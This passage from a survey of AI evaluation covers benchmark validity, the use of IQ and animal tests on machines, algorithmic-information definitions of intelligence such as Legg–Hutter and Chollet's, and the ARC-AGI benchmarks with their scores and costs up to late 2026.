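An engineer may reply that none of this matters for building better systems. DARPA's speech researchers used the word error rate for years without having to agree on what it means to understand speech. The employer in Cronbach and Meehl's example can use the block test without a theory of what it measures.

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes four uses of evaluation: improving a model during development, choosing between models, deciding whether a system is ready for use, and learning what a model can do in general. The engineer's reply works best for the first, because a developer can judge whether a change helped without making any claim about "mathematical reasoning". The developer can say that version B solved 12 more of the 200 problems than version A under the same conditions. If past checks have shown that changes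 which raise this score usually make the product more useful to customers, the developer can say that too.

The second claim does need predictive evidence, which can go out of date if developers start tuning their models to the 200 problems. The reply also doesn't support an announcement that version B "reasons better". Anyone who claims that has to show what the test measures.

Branford and Kraft go too far in saying that missing evidence of construct validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless", since a benchmark with a bad name can still help an engineer find faults. Their complaint is more convincing when a score reaches buyers, journalists or regulators, who usually know little about the benchmark beyond its name. Even a clear name can mean different things to different people. Branford and Kraft note that a software engineer may want to know whether a model's mathematics is accurate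 enough for one application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare it with human thinking. The engineer and the scientist would need different definitions and probably different tests.

### When several results support a wider claim

Developers often cite many benchmarks together, but a long list of good results may not prove a broad ability. Reynolds (2026) explains why in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, starting with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green. Call something "grue" if someone has already examined it and it is green, or if nobody has and it is blue. All the examined emeralds are both green and grue, but the next one would be green if the first pattern continues and blue if the second does. Similarly, a model that solves all 200 problems in a math benchmark may be good at mathematical reasoning,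 or only at school-style problems with easy numbers, and testing it on more problems of the same kind can't show which.

Different kinds of evidence can together make a good case that a model has an ability, if they all bear on that claim. Reynolds calls this convergence. For mathematical reasoning, the evidence could include a written test, an expert's assessment and an experiment on how the model reaches its answers. Three tests that draw on the same source material would make a much weaker case, because they could share the same flaw.

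Composition, in which the conclusion of one study becomes the starting point of the next, is riskier. For example, someone might argue that a model does well on legal questions, that lawyers catch errors in its drafts, and that the final documents will therefore be reliable. Reynolds shows that this conclusion can be wrong even if both studies are right. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a tool that searches for its own sources. If the tool misses a crucial case in 20% of its searches, which neither study measured, and the lawyers have no procedure for noticing, a fifth of the final documents are still defective.

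To catch such gaps, Reynolds recommends checking that the two studies used the same system, kinds of cases, working conditions, outcome measure and time period. If they differ in any of these, someone has to show that the difference doesn't matter.

Even a perfect match isn't enough. For example, reviewers might check 100 drafts from each of two systems and catch 90% of all the defective ones.

| | System with the higher benchmark score | System with the lower benchmark score |
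|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 10 | 40 |
| Defective drafts that reviewers catch | 5 | 40 |
| Defects left, if reviewers caught 90% from each system | 1 | 4 |
| Defects actually left | 5 | 0 |

The benchmark correctly predicts which system writes better drafts, and the 90% catch rate is also correct. But the mistakes in the better drafts are harder to spot, so an evaluator who combines the two results picks the wrong system. Measuring the catch rate separately for each system would avoid this.

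Reynolds accepts that existing theories of validity can already accommodate these checks. Two studies by different people will hardly ever match in every respect, which may make the checks sound too strict, but not every claim needs the whole chain. A law firm, for example, can run a sample of its own requests through the complete system, including the lawyers' review, and count the defects in the final documents. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the local study replaces the argument from the benchmark. It could justify using the system for that kind of request even if nobody settles whether the model is good at "legal reasoning".

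## Can tests made for people or animals be given to machines?

Psychologists have spent more than a century gathering evidence about what their tests measure, but nearly all of it comes from research on people and may not apply to machines. Giving a machine an IQ test still looks like a useful shortcut, because the test already has a scale, a human baseline and a large literature on how its items relate to one another. Few AI benchmarks have comparable evidence behind them.

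### What an IQ score tells us about a person

IQ stands for intelligence quotient, and it was originally a ratio: a child's mental age divided by actual age, times 100. A 12-year-old who performed like a typical 14-year-old had an IQ of 117. For adults, test makers now compare each person with other adults, and set the scale so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − average score) / standard deviation of scores

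If adults get 40 items right on average, with a standard deviation of 8, someone who gets 48 right has an IQ of 115. On the usual assumption that scores follow a bell curve, that is higher than about 84% of adults.

The score is useful because people's results on different mental tests are correlated. Someone who is good at completing number series will probably also do better than average on vocabulary, so an hour of puzzles gives some information about abilities the puzzles don't directly test. Psychologists call the common factor *g*, or general intelligence.

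The best-known map of these relations is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory. It is named after three psychologists who, with others, built it using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. The theory has *g* at the top, about ten broad abilities below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities below those. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), acquired knowledge, short-term memory and visual processing. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version that adds six broad abilities, such as smell and touch.

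The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory groups human abilities by how they correlate across people, and a machine's abilities may not go together in the same way. The theory is appealing as a plan for testing machines because, as Hernández-Orallo notes, its broad abilities roughly resemble the chapters of an AI textbook, such as reasoning, learning and perception.

### A short program with an average IQ

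Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, showed how badly giving human tests to machines could go wrong. Their program had about 960 lines of code and a list of about 25,000 words. It looked for keywords such as "next" and "sequence" to recognise the type of question, then applied a rule written for that type. For a number series, it checked for patterns such as adding a constant, multiplying by a constant, or summing the previous two numbers.

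The system averaged 96.27 on twelve IQ tests. It scored above 100 on eight of them, with a best result of 112.5, but only 59 and 60 on two others. It did well on tests with many numerical and logical patterns and badly on those that needed general knowledge or an understanding of language.

The program's average score of 96 overstates what it could do unaided. Sanghi and Dowe reformatted most of the questions by hand before entering them, and they hadn't written rules for most question types. If the program couldn't handle a question with five options, they gave it a fifth of a point, which is what guessing would earn on average. The inflated score hardly weakens their argument, though, since they weren't trying to show that the program was intelligent. It was an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester, and it was enough to show that a person's IQ score and a program's can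 have very different causes.

The program is an example of the "big switch" that small public benchmarks also allow. In *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues reviewed about thirty programs that took intelligence tests, going back to the 1960s, and found that very few could handle more than one kind of test. They recommend using many kinds of problem, and generating new kinds as well as new examples of the old ones, so that programmers can't write a rule for each in advance.

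### The challenge to Watson

Bringsjord and Schimanski argued almost the opposite in *What Is Artificial Intelligence? Psychometric AI as an Answer* (2003), published the same year as Sanghi and Dowe's paper. They wanted AI researchers to build systems that could do well on all established, validated tests of mental ability, including tests of creativity and mechanical skill, and they would count such a system as intelligent. Sanghi and Dowe's program would fail most of those tests, so it doesn't refute the proposal, but it does show that success on a few of them proves little.

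Psychologists took up the idea in 2011, after IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. In *A challenge to Watson*, Detterman (2011), who edited the journal *Intelligence*, offered to have researchers who study human intelligence build a set of tests that would give a computer a real IQ score. He proposed two levels. At the first, programmers could prepare for the types of question in the test. At the second, they couldn't see the types beforehand, and Detterman wrote that only a computer that passed this level "could be said to be truly intelligent".

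The second level is a sensible defence against a big switch. In their reply, *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012), Dowe and Hernández-Orallo agreed that IQ tests were a better idea than judging machines by chess or quiz shows. But they expected the examiners to pick whatever questions computers were bad at and to replace those questions as computers improved, as website owners do with CAPTCHAs. The resulting test would be good at telling people from current machines, which isn't the same as measuring intelligence.

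They also argued that a test's *g* loading, which is how strongly its scores correlate with general intelligence, can't be used to judge the test's value for machines, as psychologists partly do for people. Completing a series has a high loading in people, yet a simple program can do it. Reading distorted letters presumably has a very low loading, since people do it without thinking, but programs of the time couldn't do it. Nobody can tell from human data whether machines have a general factor of their own.

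### When the same item measures different things

Psychologists have a name for the property that fails here. A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. For a single item, this means that

P(right answer | ability a, group 1) = P(right answer | ability a, group 2)

for every level of ability, a. In words, two test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of getting the item right, whichever group they belong to.

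In one of Sanghi and Dowe's sample questions, KNOW is written as 20 23 24 32, and the test-taker must find the numbers for CODE. A person has to guess that the numbers depend on the letters' places in the alphabet, then work out that 9 has been added to each place. The answer is 12 24 13 14. A program that already stores letters as numbers and has a rule for this type of question only needs to subtract and add, so the question tests almost none of the reasoning that it tests in a person.

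Such tests can also underestimate a model. Language models read text as tokens, which often contain several letters, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) mentions that this can cause trouble with spelling. A model might therefore fail a puzzle about letters even if it could solve the same puzzle about whole words.

Invariance can fail among people too. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) gives the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking. He could communicate only slowly and through equipment, so a conventional intelligence test would have badly underestimated him.

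Researchers can look for such problems in human groups by comparing people with similar overall scores and checking whether one group finds a particular item harder. This is much more difficult with machines. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that there is no normal population of machines to sample from, and that someone could write a program that fails the easy items and gets the hard ones right. An evaluator could use the models on sale this year as the population, but the results might not hold for next year's models.

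In a chapter for the OECD, Hernández-Orallo lists six reasons not to give human tests directly to AI. The first is a lack of measurement invariance, which means that a test may not measure the same abilities in a machine as in a person. Another was that when AI was said to solve two tasks, two different systems had usually solved one each. That reason is much weaker now that a single language model can attempt almost any written test. The lack of invariance is still a problem, because a model's ability to take many tests doesn't change what those tests measure.

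### School and professional exams

Exams raise a more practical version of the same difficulty. In 2016, researchers reported that none of the AI systems they tested came close to passing science exams for American nine- and ten-year-olds. Three years later, the developers of the Aristo system described its good results on school science exams as "a significant milestone". Hernández-Orallo wasn't convinced, because small changes to the questions could still make such systems fail. His criticism was of early language models and would be unfair to current ones, which can write full proofs for new Olympiad problems.

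A more lasting objection is that examiners leave out abilities they can assume every candidate has. They have little reason to include a question that everyone gets right, because it can't separate good candidates from bad ones. A law exam doesn't check whether candidates can remember a client's instructions from last week or understand a request from their boss. A person who passes can almost certainly do both, but a model that passes might not be able to, so an employer who wants to rely on the model's result would have to test those abilities separately.

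When the stakes are high, licensing bodies already test people in more than one way. In many countries, a driving test includes questions about road signs, an eyesight check and a drive in a real car. Nobody gets a licence for passing only the written part, and a model's good result on a written professional exam calls for the same caution.

### "A Definition of AGI"

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to test the basic abilities that exams leave out. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They turned CHC into ten areas worth 10% each, so an AGI would score 100%. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop CHC, was a co-author.

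"A Definition of AGI" lists narrower abilities within each area and gives example tasks. General knowledge, for instance, has five parts worth 2% each, and one common-sense question is whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. There is no fixed dataset, so anyone can assess a system by hand against the descriptions, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but two assessors could choose different tasks and reach different scores.

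The published scores are for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Area (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
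| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The most informative score is the zero for storing long-term memories, which means keeping new information from recent experience, such as the plot of a film or a user's corrections. Most people do this without effort, so an ordinary exam would never have revealed the gap. The total is less informative about the models of late 2026, since the project's website, also called *A Definition of AGI*, lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

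*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the averaging because a high score in one area can hide a complete lack of ability in another. A system with full marks in nine areas and no lasting memory would score 90%. This is a good reason to read the ten scores as well as the total, but it doesn't affect the definition itself, since a system with a zero in any area can't reach 100%.

The choice of areas also affects the score. CHC has one broad ability for long-term memory and two for speed, but Hendrycks and colleagues split long-term memory into two areas and merged the speed abilities into one. If long-term memory counted as one area and all nine areas had equal weight, GPT-5 would score 61%.

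*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the method with fixing the areas in advance, so that a system can't pass by excelling only in a few areas that suit it. But it points out that a system can cover many areas and still fail to cope with new conditions, and that the definition doesn't specify whether performing when prompted is enough.

A deeper problem is whether the tests measure the same abilities in models as in people, a property called measurement invariance. Knowledge and reasoning are separate areas here because they are separable in people, but when Desai and colleagues compared dozens of models, they couldn't distinguish scores on reasoning benchmarks from scores on knowledge benchmarks. The ten areas are a reasonable checklist of things an educated adult can do, but the evidence that they are distinct abilities comes from people, and researchers would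 have to test whether the same is true of models.

### Google DeepMind's levels and cognitive framework

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) proposed rating how well a system performs separately from how general it is, with further levels for autonomy. The levels were meant to give people a common language, like the levels used for self-driving cars. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the scheme allowed only two degrees of generality, narrow and general, and proposed five instead.

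Neither scheme explains in detail how to test a system. Burnell and colleagues' framework, which DeepMind published in March 2026, is meant to fill that gap. It lists ten "cognitive faculties". Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

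Burnell and colleagues say that earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with people. They propose three stages:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be secret, vary in format and difficulty, and have an independent check.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
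3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system beats, and publish the ten results as a profile.

They describe a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. That standard is harder to meet than it sounds, because few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. The faculties are related, so the true share is higher, but still well below half.

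Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, they don't count speed as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They would report it separately, which seems right, since a faster chip can make a system more useful without making it better at thinking.

Tools are harder to deal with. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory. Giving people the same search engine makes the comparison fairer, but the test then measures how well the people and the system search. Burnell and colleagues accept that evaluators will have to decide how to handle tools for each test.

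So far the framework is mostly a plan. The profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues found too few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these four faculties and of executive functions. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes the work behind a winning entry on executive functions. New tests will help only if they measure the intended faculty in models as well as in people, and a model's percentile among human test-takers can't show that they do.

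### Tests made for animals

Researchers who study animals can't rely on written instructions, so they use rewards. They might put food behind a barrier and watch whether the animal finds a way round. They also have to adapt the equipment to the species, since a dolphin and a bonobo can't take a test the same way. Much of the early work was on apes, and critics called some of the resulting tests "chimpocentric".

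Rewards suit AI because many systems already learn from them, through reinforcement learning. But animal tests may be too easy or too hard for machines. Hernández-Orallo expected that many memory tasks would be trivial for computers, while navigating the real world would be too hard.

The Animal-AI Olympics, a competition held in 2019, adapted animal tests to a simulated world. The organisers gave developers a "sandbox" in which to build their own training exercises, but disclosed the test tasks only afterwards, when no further training was allowed. Because developers didn't know whether the test would involve, say, a hidden reward or a detour, they had a reason to teach their systems how objects and spaces work in general.

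This design is a good answer to the big switch. The same idea works without animals, as in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3. Hernández-Orallo warns that developers could still overfit to this style of test, for example by training systems on thousands of detours once they know detours are likely.

### What evaluators can keep from human tests

Hernández-Orallo's OECD chapter doesn't recommend throwing human tests away. It suggests borrowing their ideas and rebuilding the parts that assume a human test-taker.

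One such part is the chapter's list of fourteen abilities, which he and Karina Vold drew up by merging lists from psychology, animal research and AI. They kept two abilities separate if a person, animal or machine could conceivably master one and fail at the other, regardless of whether the two go together in people. The list separates navigation from visual processing, for example, and leaves out processing speed because that isn't really an ability.

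Evaluators can also adapt the questions. The Winograd Schema Challenge uses sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", and asks what "it" refers to. People find this easy, and the designers hoped a machine would need common sense to answer correctly. Some systems did well by exploiting patterns in the wording. Systems soon did the same on Winogrande, a much larger replacement. Hernández-Orallo concludes that evaluators have to keep looking for changes that make a system fail but not a person. When they can find only changes that make both fail, the system may really be as good as people or better.

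The human scale is the hardest part to reuse. Benchmark makers often treat the average human score as "human-level performance", which ignores how much people differ. Percentiles are better, but they depend on how widely scores vary. If nearly everyone gets between 95% and 99% on a simple task, a model with 94% falls below almost the whole population, although it makes only a few more mistakes. On a task where people's scores range from 20% to 90%, a five-point change would barely affect the model's percentile. Hernández-Orallo would therefore use human percentiles only as a last resort, and prefers a scale based on the difficulty of the tasks.

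## Can intelligence be defined and tested from mathematical principles?

To put tasks on a scale of difficulty, an evaluator needs a way to measure how hard each one is without counting how many people fail it. Since the late 1990s, a few researchers have looked for one in algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of its shortest description. They hoped to define difficulty, and eventually intelligence, in terms that apply equally to a person, an octopus and a program.

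### The shortest program that produces something

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A very short program can print a string of 1,000 binary digits that consists of 01 repeated 500 times. But if the string records 1,000 coin tosses, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string will print it. There are 2^1000 strings of this length but fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 digits, so fewer than one string in 1,000 has a program more than ten digits shorter than itself.

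The length depends on the programming language, or more formally on the "reference machine" that runs the program. One language may have a built-in command for something that takes many lines in another. But a fixed translation program lets any general-purpose language run programs written in any other, so the lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the object.

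Ray Solomonoff used the same idea to work out which objects are likely. If a computer's program is generated by random coin tosses, each extra digit in a particular program halves the chance of generating it. Patterned outputs have short programs, so they turn up far more often than patternless ones.

Solomonoff's weighting avoids an assumption behind the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no method beats any other on average if every possible problem is equally likely. Suppose a program has been given 01 ten times in a row and has to predict the next digit. If all sequences are equally likely, half of those that begin this way continue with 0 and half with 1, so following the pattern is no better than breaking it. Under Solomonoff's weighting, a sequence that breaks the pattern at this point is less likely because it needs extra instructions to specify where the break comes. If those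 take eight more binary digits, the sequence is 2^8, or 256, times less likely than one that continues the pattern, and a program that follows the pattern will be right more than 99% of the time.

A preference for simple explanations would help with many other problems too, so one system can be better than another in general. This depends on real problems being more like the patterned string than the coin tosses. Hernández-Orallo thinks they are, because physical laws and living creatures generate them. He adds that the advantage seems very small for optimisation, the search for the best of many options.

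### Letter series with a computed difficulty

The C-test, which Hernández-Orallo helped devise, applies this theory to the kind of letter series found in IQ tests. A program generates the series, keeps only those with one clearly best continuation, and calculates a difficulty, k, for each. The survey gives three examples.

| Difficulty (k) | Series | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j, ... | m |
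| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x, ... | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, ... | d |

The first series moves three letters at a time. The second alternates between two series, one running backwards (a, z, y, x) and the other skipping every second letter (a, c, e, g). The third has the block d, b, c, c starting at its fourth letter, then repeats it with each letter moved one place along the alphabet (e, c, d, d).

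The C-test measures difficulty with a variant of a complexity measure by Leonid Levin, because Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed in general. A short program may still be running after a million steps, and no method can always tell whether it will eventually print the right answer. Levin's measure adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so a ten-digit program that takes 1,024 steps has a complexity of 10 + 10, or 20. Long-running programs therefore count as complex, and a search for the simplest program can stop.

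People who took the C-test did worse on series with a higher k, and their results correlated with their IQ scores. This is good evidence that the formula captures much of what makes such puzzles hard for people. But the C-test was not a good test for machines, and work in that direction largely stopped in 2003, when a short program by Sanghi and Dowe got average scores on similar puzzles. The formula measures how hard it is to find a pattern from scratch, but a programmer who knows the kinds of pattern in advance can write a program that skips most of the search.

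### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

Completing a series is also a passive task, since nothing the test-taker does affects what comes next. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence for agents that act. They treated it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, and π is the agent.
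- μ is an environment, a program that takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The sum runs over every computable environment whose total reward stays within a fixed limit.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, on a scale from 0 to 1.

This is the survey's weighted average again, taken over every such environment, with simpler environments given more weight. An environment of complexity 10 has a weight of 2^(−10) and one of complexity 20 has a weight of 2^(−20), so the first counts 1,024 times as much. An agent that masters the simple environment and fails in 1,000 of the complex ones will score slightly higher than an agent that does the reverse.

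A program that can only play chess gets a low score, because chess is one fairly complex environment among very many. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had described earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable explanation of what it has seen, and no real computer could run it.

No one can calculate Υ exactly either, because K isn't computable. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) estimated Υ by sampling. They generated environment programs at random, using a method that produced short programs more often without computing K, and averaged an agent's rewards over the sample. Their prototype could compare simple learning programs, though a finite sample with limited running time only approximates the definition.

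The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. Two machines can disagree about the length of an environment's description by up to a fixed constant, which hardly matters when the description is a million digits long but can matter a lot when it is short. Because the weights of all the environments add up to no more than 1, a finite list of mostly short ones has nearly all the influence. If a second machine described the complex environment above in 10 digits and the simple one in 20, the 1,024-to-1 weighting would be reversed, and the order of the two agents might be too. Hernández-Orallo attributes this dependence to giving so much weight to tiny environments.

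Many tiny environments are also useless as tests because every agent gets the same reward in them or gets stuck after a few steps. Legg had suggested using only environments where agents can recover from any mistake, which helps but doesn't ensure that good agents do better than bad ones. The formula also doesn't account for speed. An agent that takes a century to choose each action scores as well as one that takes a second to choose the same action, so later proposals put time limits on the test.

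*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, as a justification for the weighting. Solomonoff's work shows what follows if simple environments are more likely, but it can't show that the situations people care about are simple. For instance, a randomly generated environment will almost never contain other agents who bargain, teach or lie, although much of human intelligence goes into dealing with such agents. Hernández-Orallo and others have proposed filling the environments with evolving agents, but Hernández-Orallo considers how to measure social intelligence an open question.

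### A universal test, and a result that went wrong

Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe tried to turn these ideas into a test for "any biological or artificial system", now or in the future. It would need no human examiner and no prior knowledge of the system being tested. It would be an "anytime" test, which could be stopped at any point and still give a score, though the score would become more reliable the longer the test ran. It would start with very simple environments and adjust their complexity and pace to the subject's performance. Each kind of subject could have its own interface, as long as the items stayed equally difficult.

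Researchers tried a simplified version on people and on Q-learning, a standard learning method that estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation. The results looked sensible within each group, but the two groups had similar scores. Q-learning can't hold a conversation, plan a journey or do most other things that people do, so people should have scored far higher on a valid test of general intelligence.

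This result refuted the claim that the test, as built, measured general intelligence on a common scale. It didn't refute the definition, because the test as built differed from the design. It didn't adapt to the subject, used simple patterns, and included no noise or social behaviour. Hernández-Orallo thinks these simplifications probably explain the result. Comparing people with machines was still useful, because a test given only to machines may rank them in a plausible order, and nobody would discover that it ranks a person beside a simple algorithm.

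He then proposed "universal psychometrics", which would study the abilities of people, animals, machines and mixtures of them within one theory. Researchers would define each ability mathematically as a class of tasks and compute the difficulty of each task from the task itself, so scores would not depend on who else had taken the test, except for social abilities. IQ research instead looks for test results that correlate across people. Merging two classes of tasks gives a broader ability, and the class of all cognitive tasks corresponds to general intelligence. The theory also allows for tests designed for one kind of subject, which could be more efficient.

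### Intelligence as efficient learning

All the measures so far reward performance, however the agent came by it. Chollet objected to this in 2019, because a developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Leaving out the weights for each task's importance and the average over different ways of training, his formula is roughly

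intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. Priors are the knowledge the system starts with, and experience is what it learns from afterwards. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same task, each starting with 10 units of relevant prior knowledge. If one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 990, the denominators (priors plus experience) are 20 and 1,000, and the first system is 50 times as intelligent by this measure.

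Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly either. Unlike Legg and Hutter, who include every computable environment, he limits the tasks to ones that matter to people.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) approves of the definition but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning. This doubt seems right, because a person who has stopped learning new skills may still show great intelligence in using old ones.

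### ARC-AGI-1: coloured grids

Chollet published a benchmark alongside his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, green lines enclose some empty squares, and the rule is to colour the enclosed squares yellow. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the rules are meant to require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. The benchmark is therefore designed to limit priors and experience, but it doesn't measure them. The score is the percentage of puzzles solved.

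The human baseline depends on who takes the test. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private puzzles, but nothing suggests they were typical. In a separate study, 1,729 online workers averaged 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on the harder public evaluation set.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that language models' scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 98.5%, and nine later entries in ARC Prize's results table have the same score, so the test is now saturated.

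### ARC-AGI-2: harder grids

The second version appeared in March 2025, with the same format and harder puzzles. About nine or ten people tried each puzzle, and it stayed in the set if at least two of them solved it within two attempts. People can therefore solve every puzzle in the set, but most of those who tried a given puzzle may have failed.

The best model in ARC Prize's comparison scored 8.6% in mid-2025, and by November 2026 GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%. Progress was just as fast in the yearly competition, where entries run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the hidden puzzles rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the Grand Prize.

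ARC Prize reports cost alongside the score because a system that tries thousands of answers per puzzle isn't efficient. The table shows some of the published scores and costs, and two estimates for version 3.

| Test | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3, smaller budget (December 2024) | 75.7% | $27 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3, larger budget (December 2024) | 87.5% | about $4,600 at the same prices |
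| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4 (mid-2025) | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner (2025) | 24% | $0.20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (December 2025) | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Poetiq's system (December 2025) | 54% | $30 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up (September 2026) | 62.7% | at least $190 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's set-up (September 2026) | 99.9% | at least $139 |

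*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) calculates that the cost of achieving a high score on ARC-AGI-1 fell about 390-fold in a year. Some of that saving was easy because o3's expensive run had used 1,024 samples per puzzle.

Scoring well on the second version has become cheap. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry from late 2026, a compressed open model that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard using four modest graphics processors for twelve hours. If the run covered all 240 hidden puzzles, each took twelve minutes of one processor's time. At under a dollar an hour per processor, that is less than 20 cents a puzzle, about the cost of the 24% system a year earlier.

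### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The third version, from March 2026, replaces the grids with 135 small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules, the controls or the aim. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the player must find out by experiment what the guards do and how to get past them. ARC Prize says the games test exploration, building a model of the world, setting goals, and planning.

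The score is based on the number of actions a player takes, which is closer to Chollet's definition than a percentage of right answers. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions among those who completed each level. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) counts the test as beaten when a system matches this efficiency on average across all the private games, which it has never seen. Every frontier model scored below 1% at launch, according to R&D World.

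In July a dispute arose over the set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% under the official scaffold, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model scored 38.3% overall when it could keep its reasoning and condense long records, ahead of Claude Opus 5's official 30.2%. With these settings, it also completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

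The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet's reply, which was to allow general settings that every customer can use and forbid software built for the benchmark. This distinction is reasonable, since a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly. ARC Prize now reports results for a standard set-up, in which the model keeps only the notes it writes, and for another that uses the developer's own memory features.

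The difference is still large, and it changes which model ranks first. In late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with OpenAI's memory features but 70.3% in the standard set-up, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. Gemini 4 Argon scores 97.5% and 49.8%.

Counting actions also leaves out the cost of thinking between them. ARC Prize had expected models to need more exploration than people, even on games the models solved, but GPT-6 Astra took about half as many actions per level as the median person. Its best run cost $18,817 and covered only some of the 135 games, so it cost more than $139 a game. The human testers received about $13 a game before bonuses. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that folding data, time, computing and risk into a single count of actions is an "opinionated decision".

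### Did the models get better at learning, or was the test learnable?

There is good evidence that developers could prepare systems for the grid puzzles. OpenAI included public training puzzles in o3's training. The team that won the 2025 competition needed hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach 24%. ARC Prize also noticed a model using the benchmark's numbering of the colours, although the prompt hadn't mentioned colours. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concluded that the models' reasoning was still limited by how well their knowledge covered the subject.

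In Chollet's formula, all this preparation belongs in the denominator as experience, but the test score doesn't account for it. A system that practised on 300,000 puzzles and one that had never seen a coloured grid can both score 90%, but by his definition the second is far more intelligent. Cost per task doesn't correct for this, because it includes only the computing done during the test.

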